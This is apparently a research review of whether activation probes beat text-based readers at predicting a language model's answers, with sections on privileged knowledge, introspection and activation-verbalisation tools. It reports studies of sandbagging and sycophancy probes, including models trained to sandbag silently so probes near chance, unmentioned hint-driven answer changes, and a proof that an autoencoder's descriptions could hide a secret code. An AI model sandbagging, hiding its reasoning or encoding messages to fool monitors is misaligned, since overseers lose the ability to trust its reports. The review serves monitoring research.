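Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (*Knowing Before Saying*, 2025) predicted whether a chain of thought would end in a correct answer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at temperature zero on three sets of mathematics problems. Each combination of model and problem set had 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, half of which ended in correct answers. The probe was a small neural network that read the activation vector at the last token. The text reader, BERT, received the same question and reasoning. The researchers seem to have kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on its output, which would make it weaker than a fine-tuned BERT.

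Before the first token of reasoning, the probe was more accurate in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. The accuracies have no reported confidence intervals, but with 1,000 test problems, each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. So the largest leads are probably real, but the smallest could be due to chance.

BERT tended to become less accurate on Llama's answers as it received more text. On Chinese school exam problems, its accuracy fell from 66.2% with the question alone to 62.4% with the complete reasoning. An ideal reader couldn't have become less accurate with more text. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the reasoning became too complex for BERT to follow. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens, and a question with a long solution can exceed that.

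On Mistral's answers to AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, however, BERT outperformed the probe from 60% to 90% of the way through the response. When Mistral's calculation matched none of the options, it often wrote that the question must contain a mistake, and a text reader can easily learn to spot such remarks. Over the last tenth of the response, the probe's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. By then the model had usually stated its answer, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

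Another drawback of placing the cut at a percentage of the finished response is that it reveals the response's total length. Someone who sees 150 tokens and knows that they are half the response can work out that the whole response has 300. Longer solutions go wrong more often, so the length of the prefix helps predict whether the solution is wrong. Probes and text readers can both use this information, but neither could do so while the model was still writing.

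Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a text classifier at the end of the reasoning. The probe's AUROC of 0.81 exceeded the text classifier's by 0.035 on the smaller model (95% interval 0.032 to 0.039) and 0.036 on the larger one (0.032 to 0.040). Both intervals are well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the leads. But the researchers had decided before the evaluation that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the activations, and both leads were smaller.

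The text classifier in that comparison used boosted decision trees, which can combine features in complicated ways. Logistic regression on the same eleven features scored only 0.755 and 0.738. The probe would have beaten it by 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass the test. Neither classifier follows the mathematical argument, and a language model that could follow it might do better. The probe might also do better without the padding error, which caused its readings to be taken too early in the text.

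The same researchers also tried to find the step at which a failed attempt became unrecoverable. A simple text reader that only counted the steps, and always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through, came within two steps 46.9% of the time. A probe they trained for this purpose came that close 46.3% of the time, a difference of −0.6 points (−2.6 to 1.4), so it showed no clear advantage over counting.

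The form in which a classifier receives the activations also matters. In another test, a classifier received one failed attempt and had to predict whether the problem was too hard for the model from the start or a particular step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. For the larger model, a classifier on the plain activations scored 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best of twelve baselines without activations. The researchers then passed the activations through a transcoder, a separately trained network that represents them with 40 times as many numbers, most of them zero. This raised the score to 0.721. As in the exclusive-or example, the extra step added no information but let a linear classifier use more of the information already in the activations.

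### A cut before any answer

Kirin made the most thorough comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), after finding faults in an earlier version of the work. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

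At first, Kirin cut each response just before the line headed "FINAL ANSWER". Activations at that point predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.652 for features such as length and the model's confidence. But when Kirin audited the responses to 510 of the questions, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a predictor could succeed by checking that conclusion.

A second fault affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To keep the correct number out of the text, Kirin had ended each prefix just before that number first appeared, if that was before the final-answer line. But whether and where the correct number appears depends on whether the model gets the answer right, so where the prefix ended partly revealed the label.

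For the new test, Kirin generated answers to 599 fresh puzzles and used only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response. An automatic detector removed any response that had already stated an answer by that point, leaving 412 test responses, of which 45 ended in a wrong answer. Kirin fixed the detector and the thresholds before generating the data, and chose 48 tokens because it was the longest cutoff at which at least three quarters of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. Every prefix contained the same number of generated tokens, so that number carried no information about the answer.

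The probe averaged the activations over the whole prefix and applied a linear classifier. Kirin compared it with four other predictors:

| Predictor | First set | First set, relabelled | Second set | Pairs in second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.530 | – |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 | – | – | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.552 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
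| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.701 | 0.719 |

Token confidence is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. TF-IDF is a simple method that weights words and word fragments by how distinctive they are, without representing their meaning. Kirin trained two language models, Qwen and DeBERTa, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens.

On the first set, the conclusion depends on the text reader. The probe beat token confidence by 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365), TF-IDF by 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) and Qwen by 0.206 (0.074 to 0.324), but it did not beat DeBERTa (difference −0.012, −0.081 to 0.054). Without the DeBERTa comparison, the other three results would have been good grounds for saying that the activations held more usable information than the text. DeBERTa is the smaller of the two language models, so a larger reader isn't necessarily a stronger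 one.

That tie is fragile. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and the original labels used its last answer. Relabelling each response by its first answer changed 77 of 1,745 labels and left only 29 wrong answers in the test set. DeBERTa's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523, which is close to chance, while the probe's rose slightly. Perhaps DeBERTa had mostly learned to recognise responses in which the model would change its answer later, but it is hard to tell from so few errors and only one training run for each reader. On a second, larger set of puzzles with the new labels, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683.

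### Difficult questions

A probe can predict errors by detecting which questions are difficult, without detecting anything about a particular chain of thought. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. A probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones will have an AUROC of 0.75, which is almost the figure Kirin's probe reached on the first set.

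Difficulty is a property of the question, which is part of the text, so a baseline that leaves it out understates how much information the text contains. On the first set of puzzles, proof length and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686, far above that of token confidence.

The second set contained 1,164 new puzzles, all from the two hardest levels. This time Kirin's baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including the proof length, the number of rules and which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, so the activations added 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109). Compared with token confidence alone, the activations would have appeared to add 0.153.

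The interval only just includes zero, and even that depends on how the software happened to divide questions of equal group size among the cross-validation folds. Kirin's code didn't fix this division, and in 31 random divisions, the interval excluded zero 16 times.

Kirin included the correct option in the baseline, though nobody would know it for a new question, because a probe could find it in the activations. On first-set responses that turned out wrong, a probe trained to predict the model's eventual option picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's eventual option only 17% of the time. Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, where a probe usually predicted the model's wrong answers. Kirin's probe had mainly learned to find the correct option because Ouro had written only 48 tokens and most of its answers in the probe's training data were correct.

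### Two answers to one question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect response to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin had 73 such test pairs in the second set. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of them (64% to 83%), while token confidence and the question features did so in 52%. The activations therefore contained information about the particular run, as expected given the sampler's choices in the first 48 tokens.

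The text readers also detected the evidence, with DeBERTa ranking 72% of the pairs correctly and TF-IDF 75%. TF-IDF uses only words and fragments, so the evidence must have been fairly easy to detect from the wording. Qwen was again weaker, and the probe beat it by 0.095 (0.019 to 0.170) over all 237 pairs in the second set.

Kirin then looked at when each response first gave an answer. In 78% of the pairs, the incorrect response answered earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. So the probe, like the text readers, seems to have mostly detected that the model was about to answer too soon. This fits the idea that the model makes mistakes by answering too quickly, but Kirin ran the timing analysis after seeing the main results.

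Kirin also tested more directly for the eventual answer, using pairs of responses to the same question that ended in different options. The probe for the model's option matched each response to its own option 54% of the time (47% to 61%), consistent with chance. At this early point, the activations helped predict whether Ouro would be right, but there was no clear sign that they held the option it would choose in that run.

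The result for pairs didn't clearly carry over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on a new set of GSM8K problems (45% to 61%) and 57% on another version of Ouro (46% to 67%). The model rarely makes mistakes on GSM8K, and the other version had written little reasoning by the cut, so neither test rules out a similar effect.

### The next event in a story

Targets other than right and wrong answers show how the comparison changes with distance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model divided the stories into events and labeled whether each event changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then used a probe to predict these labels for upcoming events from the activations at the end of the current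 one.

The text readers took embeddings as input, which are vectors that a general-purpose Google model computed from exactly the same story prefix as the activations. One embedding covered the whole prefix, and another averaged the embeddings of its separate parts. The researchers trained the same kind of linear classifier on the embeddings as on the activations, using the same stories.

The predictions were scored by average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks the real cases above the rest. For the next event, the activations beat the better of the two text readers by 0.041 to 0.090, depending on the model, and every lead was statistically significant after correction for 120 tests. The activations still predicted better than chance at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they never significantly beat both text readers.

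One would expect this pattern if the activations at the end of an event include preparations for the next few sentences, while the distant plot depends on themes and characters that any summary of the story would contain. Part of the pattern may also be statistical, because few stories are long enough to test the furthest events, so a small lead there would be hard to detect.

An embedding is also a limited text reader because it compresses the whole prefix into 3,072 numbers that aren't tailored to any particular task. For three of the four models, an embedding of only the most recent passage predicted the next event better than either main text reader, though not as well as the activations. Jung and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only over these particular representations of the text. Fine-tuning a language model to predict the events, as Kirin did with DeBERTa, would have been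 a harder test.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model's next-token probabilities can serve as an alternative to a probe and take little effort to obtain. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses them to test whether a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details. One of its physics problems asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the right answer, 36 joules, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

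The researchers wrote families of four such prompts and used a computer algebra system to check that the changed detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe on layer 18 predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760 over 135 families, compared with 0.651 for TF-IDF on the words of the prompt.

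They also trained a classifier on only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and it scored 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the test didn't establish a difference between them. The probe's score may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the best of 28 layers.

Computing the entropy baseline requires the model's weights, so it isn't a text reader in the ordinary sense. It uses a single number from the end of the same computation that the probe reads halfway through. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence of how much a person could learn from the prompt, but it suggests that the model's output already reflects much of what the probe detects. Using that output is also simpler than training a probe on thousands of numbers. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing probes with a trained baseline of this kind by default,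 since their own probe would have looked much more impressive if compared only with TF-IDF.

A classifier on the model's chain of thought did worse still, at 0.599, although it could read text that came after the probe's cutoff. The classifier may have been too weak for the extra text to help, or the reasoning may not have mentioned the irrelevant detail. The probe scored 0.750 when the researchers held out whole areas of physics, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels.

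### Taking the evidence out of the text

If a probe mainly detects what is already clear from the text, its accuracy should fall when that text is removed. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. The researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt or remarks in the chain of thought. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting.

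They also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. These models differ from the original ones in their weights as well as their text, so the missing remarks may not explain the whole drop. Still, a probe would be most valuable when a model doesn't mention its behavior, and in those cases the probes detected sandbagging barely better than chance.

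*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked malicious requests below harmless ones, so they could still separate the two groups, but the cue they had learned now predicted the wrong label.

Both works concern behaviour or intent that is present in the text or the current run, whereas an eventual answer may be thousands of tokens ahead. They show why a high score on ordinary data is weak evidence of how a probe would perform without explicit clues, but they don't show that probes for answers depend on such clues.

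### Making the comparison fair

The studies used different targets and scores, so the sizes of the leads below aren't comparable from one row to another.

| Study and target | Cut | Text reader | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: unsafe response | End of reasoning | GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 17 points of F1 |
| Afzal and colleagues: correct answer | Before reasoning | BERT | 1.6 to 7.3 points of accuracy |
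| Subhnil and colleagues: correct answer | End of reasoning | Trees on eleven features | 0.035 and 0.036 AUROC |
| Mishra and colleagues: sensitivity to details | End of prompt | TF-IDF | 0.11 AUROC |
| Jung and colleagues: next event | End of an event | Embeddings | 0.041 to 0.090 average precision |
| Kirin: correct answer, first set | 48 tokens | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | −0.012 AUROC (−0.081 to 0.054) |
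| Kirin: pairs in second set | 48 tokens | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.021 AUROC (−0.087 to 0.121) |

Most of the clear wins for activations are over text readers that only count features, use fixed vectors or had no training on the task. The exceptions are ModernBERT and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost even after fine-tuning. The prompted models in Chan and colleagues' study date from 2025, and current ones read far better, so the gap might be smaller today. This doesn't prove that a strong enough practical reader would always catch up, because the fine-tuned DeBERTa has been tested on only one family of puzzles.

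A fair comparison must also give the probe and the text reader the same prefix. Because of the padding error, Subhnil and colleagues' probe often saw less of the text than their classifier did. Kirin deliberately made an uneven comparison in a test of when to withhold an answer. The baseline knew how each response ended and how often four sampled responses to the same question agreed, and adding the early probe to it gave no measurable improvement. That result is useful to someone who can wait for all four samples to finish, but it doesn't show what the text contained at 48 tokens.

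Test questions must also be absent from the predictor's training data, or the predictor can learn which questions the model gets wrong. Subhnil and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their data in two ways. The smaller model's probe scored 0.817 when attempts at the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.814 when each problem was confined to one or the other. The difference was small, but they had 35,854 problems, and a study with a few hundred would be more vulnerable.

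### What a win or a tie can show

The model and the probe together make up a text reader, so Kirin's probe showed that a reader of the prompt and those 48 tokens can score 0.758. DeBERTa then scored 0.770 on the same data. Each success, from text or from activations, raises the known minimum score for the ideal reader. The probe's lead of 0.243 over token confidence measures how much token confidence misses, so it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

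Better performance by a text reader is equally limited as evidence. BERT outperformed the probe on some of Mistral's algebra answers, which shows that one probe on one token's activations missed some information. Another layer, more token positions or a different classifier might have recovered it, as the transcoder did for Subhnil and colleagues.

Two predictors can also tie while relying on different evidence. In Kirin's second set, the activations scored 0.683 and the baseline with question features scored 0.681, but combining them raised the score to 0.734. If that gain is real, the two were catching partly different errors. In contrast, Subhnil and colleagues' probe beat the text features, and combining them gave about 0.815 on the smaller model, compared with 0.814 for the probe alone. The text features seem to have added almost nothing that the probe had missed.

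Over Kirin's 237 pairs, DeBERTa and the probe each scored 0.738. They could have been right about exactly the same pairs or disagreed on as many as half. Conditional probing with DeBERTa's prediction as the baseline would show how much the activations add.

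## Whether the reader must know the model

A text reader can extract all the information in the prefix and still lack facts about the model that wrote it. In Kirin's comparison, DeBERTa could learn about Ouro only from labelled responses, while the probe received vectors that Ouro's weights had produced. Some researchers suspect that such vectors contain information about a model that no outside reader of its text can find out, which they call privileged knowledge.

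### When the weights are unknown

The proof that the text sets the limit treats the weights θ as fixed. To a reader who doesn't know them, θ is one more unknown, and

H = f(θ, S)

Different models turn the same prefix into different activations, so I(Y; H | S), the information about the answer that the activations add beyond the text, can be greater than zero.

Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the activations also contain information about the weights, such as a tendency the model acquired in fine-tuning.

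Suppose a reader knows that one of two models is running and that each is equally likely. At temperature zero, the first model always answers a certain question with A, and the second always answers it with B. The cut comes at the end of the question, so the text so far is the same in both cases.

| What the reader has | Information about the answer |
|---|---|
| The question | 0 bits |
| The question and the activations | 1 bit |
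| The question and the model's identity | 1 bit |
| All three | 1 bit |

The activations are worth a full bit here because they show which model is running. Someone who already knew that would gain nothing from them. In general, once S is given, the activations can help predict the answer only through what they reveal about θ, so by the data-processing inequality

I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; θ | S)

The text can also reveal some of this information. If the two models have begun to reason, and the style of the reasoning identifies the right model 90% of the time, the text carries 0.53 bits about the answer and the activations add the other 0.47.

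To gain the bit from the activations, however, the reader must know which activations go with which answer. The reader can learn this from the two models' weights or from labelled examples of both models.

Secrets that developers train into a model are a real example of this. Denamganaï reports that Karvonen and colleagues used a tool called an activation oracle to recover such secrets from a model's activations, although the conversation never mentioned them. Someone who read only the text and had no experience with that model would have had no evidence of them.

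### A reader with a record of the model's answers

Studies of early decoding usually train and test each probe on a single model. The weights don't vary within such a study, so the original bound applies to its data even if nobody has looked at them. The text reader lacks experience of the model, but it can get that from the labelled answers used to train the probe.

In the two-model example, a single past answer to the same question would tell the reader which model is running. So would an answer to any other question on which the two models differ. This puts a limit on the total advantage that activations can have. Suppose the reader predicts the answers to n questions in turn and learns each answer afterwards. Write "past" for the earlier questions and answers. If the choice of questions doesn't depend on the model, the chain rule gives

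Σ I(Yᵢ; Hᵢ | Sᵢ, past) ≤ I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ Ent(θ)

With two equally likely models, the activations can add at most 1 bit over the whole series, however long it is. With a thousand equally likely models, the limit is about 10 bits.

For real weights, this limit is too high to matter. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-R1's weights come to about 5.4 trillion bits, and a record of ten thousand answers reveals only a tiny part of them. The activations' advantage should shrink as the record grows, as it did for Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian agent, but how fast will depend on the kind of question. A model that mishandles fractions will probably do so again, but whether it remembers who directed one obscure film is much weaker evidence of whether it remembers who directed another. If activations keep an advantage over a well-trained text reader, questions about isolated facts are a likely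 place to find it.

### Probes on other models' activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in three open-weight models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered factual recall questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and mathematics problems from MATH and GSM1K, all at temperature zero. The task was to predict whether the model's answer would be correct.

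For each target model, the researchers trained a self-probe on its activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They also trained external probes on the same correctness labels, but with activations from a different model given the same question. An external probe is in effect a reader of the text that has also learned from the target's past results, since its input doesn't depend on the target's weights. The other models included an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. The main probes were all logistic regressions, one for every fifth layer, and the researchers averaged the AUROC over layers.

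On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a source of external activations, the self-probes scored between 0.014 below and 0.021 above the best external probe on the factual datasets. Only Gemma's leads were significant. Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting whether other models would be correct, so they seem to be more informative about questions in general, which isn't privileged knowledge. On GSM1K, the self-probes did worse than the best external probe for all four models.

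Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real effect. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose Llama's activations show that Llama has failed to recall some fact. Qwen has probably failed too, so a probe on Llama's activations can predict Qwen's mistake without any information about Qwen. Even if each model had privileged knowledge of its own success, the external probe would still do well by using the other model's activations.

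To remove this effect, they trained the same probes on all the questions but tested them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. If they had also trained them only on those questions, an external probe could have learned to predict whether its own model was right and then give the opposite answer.

On these questions, self-probes significantly outperformed external probes in all nine combinations of the three models and the three factual datasets. They had no significant lead on either mathematics dataset. The researchers report a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The leads in AUROC itself were smaller. With Qwen3-32B among the external models, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original targets, and seven of the nine remained significant.

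The probes' scores can be calculated from the two ways of reporting the lead. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, so the distance was 0.5 and the probes scored about 0.50 and 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the self-probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. Even at the best layer they stayed below 0.6, so the activations were poor predictors on the questions where they had an advantage.

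The test also handicaps the external probe. In training, signs that Llama knows the answer are good evidence that Qwen does too, but on the disagreements the same signs are always misleading. Part of the gap may come from this misleading information in the other model's activations rather than useful information in the target's. Either way, some model's activations must hold information specific to that model, so the result is evidence for privileged knowledge. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much a self-probe would add on ordinary questions, where its lead was close to zero.

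The pattern across layers fits the idea that the advantage comes from recalling facts. In the early layers, the factual gap was about zero or slightly negative. It became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth. On MATH the gap stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave similar results.

Much of what the probes detect seems to be how familiar the model is with the things named in a question. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since words like "savings account" don't show how hard a sum is. Any reader can see which names a question contains, but how familiar they are to a model depends on its training. The difficulty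 of a calculation varies less between models, which would explain why other models' activations predict it just as well.

### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found no advantage for self-prediction, but they fine-tuned whole language models instead of training probes. They trained each of Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether its own answers and the other model's answers to MMLU questions would be correct. If a model's internal states hold privileged knowledge, the fine-tuned Llama should predict Llama's correctness better than the fine-tuned Qwen does, because it processes questions much as the original Llama does.

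When the predictors could see the response, Qwen was better at predicting both models, probably because it can answer more of the questions correctly and check the response. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the response. Llama then predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate.

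They also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight models. It was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight predictors that each specialised in one model. It worked on models outside its training data too. On Phi-3-mini it was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers, and on Qwen3-32B it was about as accurate as a predictor trained on that model's answers. So training a text reader on other models' answers can replace much of the training on the model it predicts.

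Naming the model that had answered still helped a little. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the training prompts lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%.

The main predictor read the complete response, including the stated answer, so its success is little evidence about what happens when the text is cut off in the middle of the reasoning. The result is also an average over many questions on which models tend to agree, so it is compatible with the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found where models disagree.

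### Models that predict their own behaviour

Whether an answer will be correct depends partly on the question, so privileged knowledge might matter more for predicting what a particular model will write, which depends more on the model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of their own hypothetical responses, such as the third letter of what they would write for a given prompt. They compared a model trained to predict itself with a second model trained on the same record of the first one's behaviour. Llama-3-70B's predictions of itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks or to tasks unlike those in training.

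Binder and colleagues interpret this as introspection, meaning that the model gains knowledge from its internal states that its training data did not supply. A sceptic commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the work, suggested that the model may simply treat the task as a request for the third letter of the answer to the original question, and work that out. Self-prediction would then be a form of forced answering, which requires the right weights but no ability to inspect internal states.

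*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. If two models learned from different data, one may predict itself better than the other predicts it simply because the models differ.

Which account is right matters little for the comparison between text and activations. A model that predicts itself is a text reader with almost the same weights as the target. Its success shows that a record of past behaviour did not fully substitute for those weights, at least for GPT-4o with the amount of training it had.

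The later paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage in explanations. A model's explanation of its own behaviour was more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Private reasoning text might explain this advantage in reasoning models, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, whose models don't reason before they answer.

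A probe can easily find information that a model still fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a strong artificial signal to the activations of one of them, and asked the model which one it was. When the model had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe identified the sentence 98% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. The finished base model was right 90% of the time. Before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A model may therefore learn to report such a signal without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

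### Correctness and the model's own verdict

A probe trained to predict correctness may really detect the model's opinion of its answer. The two usually agree, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and Lu then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Keeping only confident verdicts gives four groups:

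| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Lu recorded the activations at the last token of the answer, before asking for the verdict. Write a, b, c and d for the average activation vector in each group. One way to build a probe is to take the direction a − d, from wrong answers that the model rejects to right answers that it accepts. This is the sum of two other directions:

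a − d = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)] + ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

The first bracket compares right answers with wrong ones, and the second compares accepted answers with rejected ones. The two usually agree, but they conflict in groups B and C, where a probe for correctness should score B above C and a probe for the verdict should do the reverse.

Beyond the early layers, the combined direction usually ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. Lu also built a direction from the correctness labels alone. In all eight tests where Lu derived this direction from one subject and applied it to the other, it too followed the model's verdict. The verdict part of the combined direction transferred between subjects in every model, while the correctness part tended to rank the conflict cases the wrong way round.

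Lu deliberately chose unusual cases, using only questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and then only confident verdicts. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary correctness probe would be misled, but they do suggest what privileged knowledge about correctness might consist of. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found could come from early signs of whether the model will believe its answer. This is uncertain because their probes read the end of the question, before there was an answer to judge. If this explanation is right, a reader who can question the model could get much of the same information by asking.

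### Putting activations into words

A person can't read an activation vector directly, so several tools use a second language model to describe it in words. These descriptions might convey privileged knowledge to a reader. But a correct description may instead come from the input text, which the activations also encode, or from the second model's own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined the tests that developers had used for such tools. In a typical test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, and the describing model must name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave the describing model the text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, it was right 64% of the time on average over six such tasks. The better of two activation-based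 methods also averaged 64%, and the other averaged 38%. Passing these tests therefore requires no information from the activations beyond what the text supplies.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as those from the better activation method on most tasks. So the describing model could be recovering the input and then answering from general knowledge.

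A harder test used facts that only the target model knew. The researchers fine-tuned the target, Llama, on biographies of invented people, with invented home countries and favourite foods. The describing model scored zero on every kind of question about these people. After the researchers trained it on the invented facts too, it scored between 15% and 47%, depending on the question and method.

But it did about as well, between 12% and 50%, when given activations from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on facts about these people. A faithful description of those activations would have scored zero, so the describing model must have been answering largely from information in its own weights.

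Activation oracles are language models that developers fine-tune to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the oracles released for Qwen3 models. Most of the oracles' training consists of predicting tokens near a given activation, and many of their apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text. On three tasks where paraphrase couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

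One of those tasks was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. Another task was to distinguish ordinary reasoning from cases where a model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the change without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't do this reliably. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, including predicting the next token and detecting, before the text was affected, that someone had subtly altered the activations. Their failures on the other tasks may reflect how they were trained rather than what the activations contain.

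Denamganaï tested a third kind of tool on a question where a reader without the weights should have something to gain. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One writes a short English description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. The question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the procedure was as follows:

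1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint. The model replies with a single letter and no reasoning.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint caused the answer.
3. As a control, point the same hint at the option the model chose unaided. If the model keeps its answer, the hint made no difference.
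4. Take the activation just before the model writes its letter, and try to tell the two cases apart.

In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the option it recommends, but not what the model would have said without the hint. Someone with the weights could find out by running the question again with the hint removed, but the activations might give anyone else new information.

A linear probe could partly distinguish hints that changed an answer from control hints. Its AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on MMLU questions, and 0.72 and 0.76 on a second benchmark. Part of this performance could reflect knowledge of the right answers, because the hints that changed an answer pointed to wrong options while most control hints pointed to right ones. On Qwen's MMLU questions, a rule that predicts the hint changed the answer whenever the recommended option is wrong would score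 0.82, higher than the probe's 0.73. Stronger evidence comes from the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where this rule is useless. The probe scored 0.84 on those, though with an interval from 0.67 to 0.96.

The autoencoders' descriptions conveyed almost none of this. The 465 descriptions for Qwen and the 630 for Gemma covered the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due, but none mentioned a hint. Denamganaï gave the descriptions to several automatic readers and scored each reader on a scale where 0% was its result with mismatched descriptions and 100% was a perfect result. No reader scored above 8%. Readers did no better with descriptions from an activation oracle, which was tested only on Gemma, or with lists of the words that the activation most favoured.

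On the questions where every hint was wrong, a language model that read Qwen's transcript covered 17% of the distance, perhaps by judging how persuasive the hint was. With Gemma's transcript, it covered only 4%. On this task, the probe had information about the model that readers of the transcript mostly lacked, and the descriptions did not convey it.

The descriptions also left out facts that were plain in the transcript, such as which kind of hint the prompt contained. This may be because training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a description that makes sense to a reader. If the describing model replaced its words according to a secret code and the reconstructing model reversed the code, every reconstruction would stay the same, but someone who took the description at face value would read false statements. The proof doesn't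 show that trained autoencoders behave this way, and Denamganaï found no sign that a private code explained the poor results for Qwen's autoencoder. The hint experiment also covered only one token position per prompt, so a description of another position might have mentioned the hint.

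## When the visible text is not everything the model used

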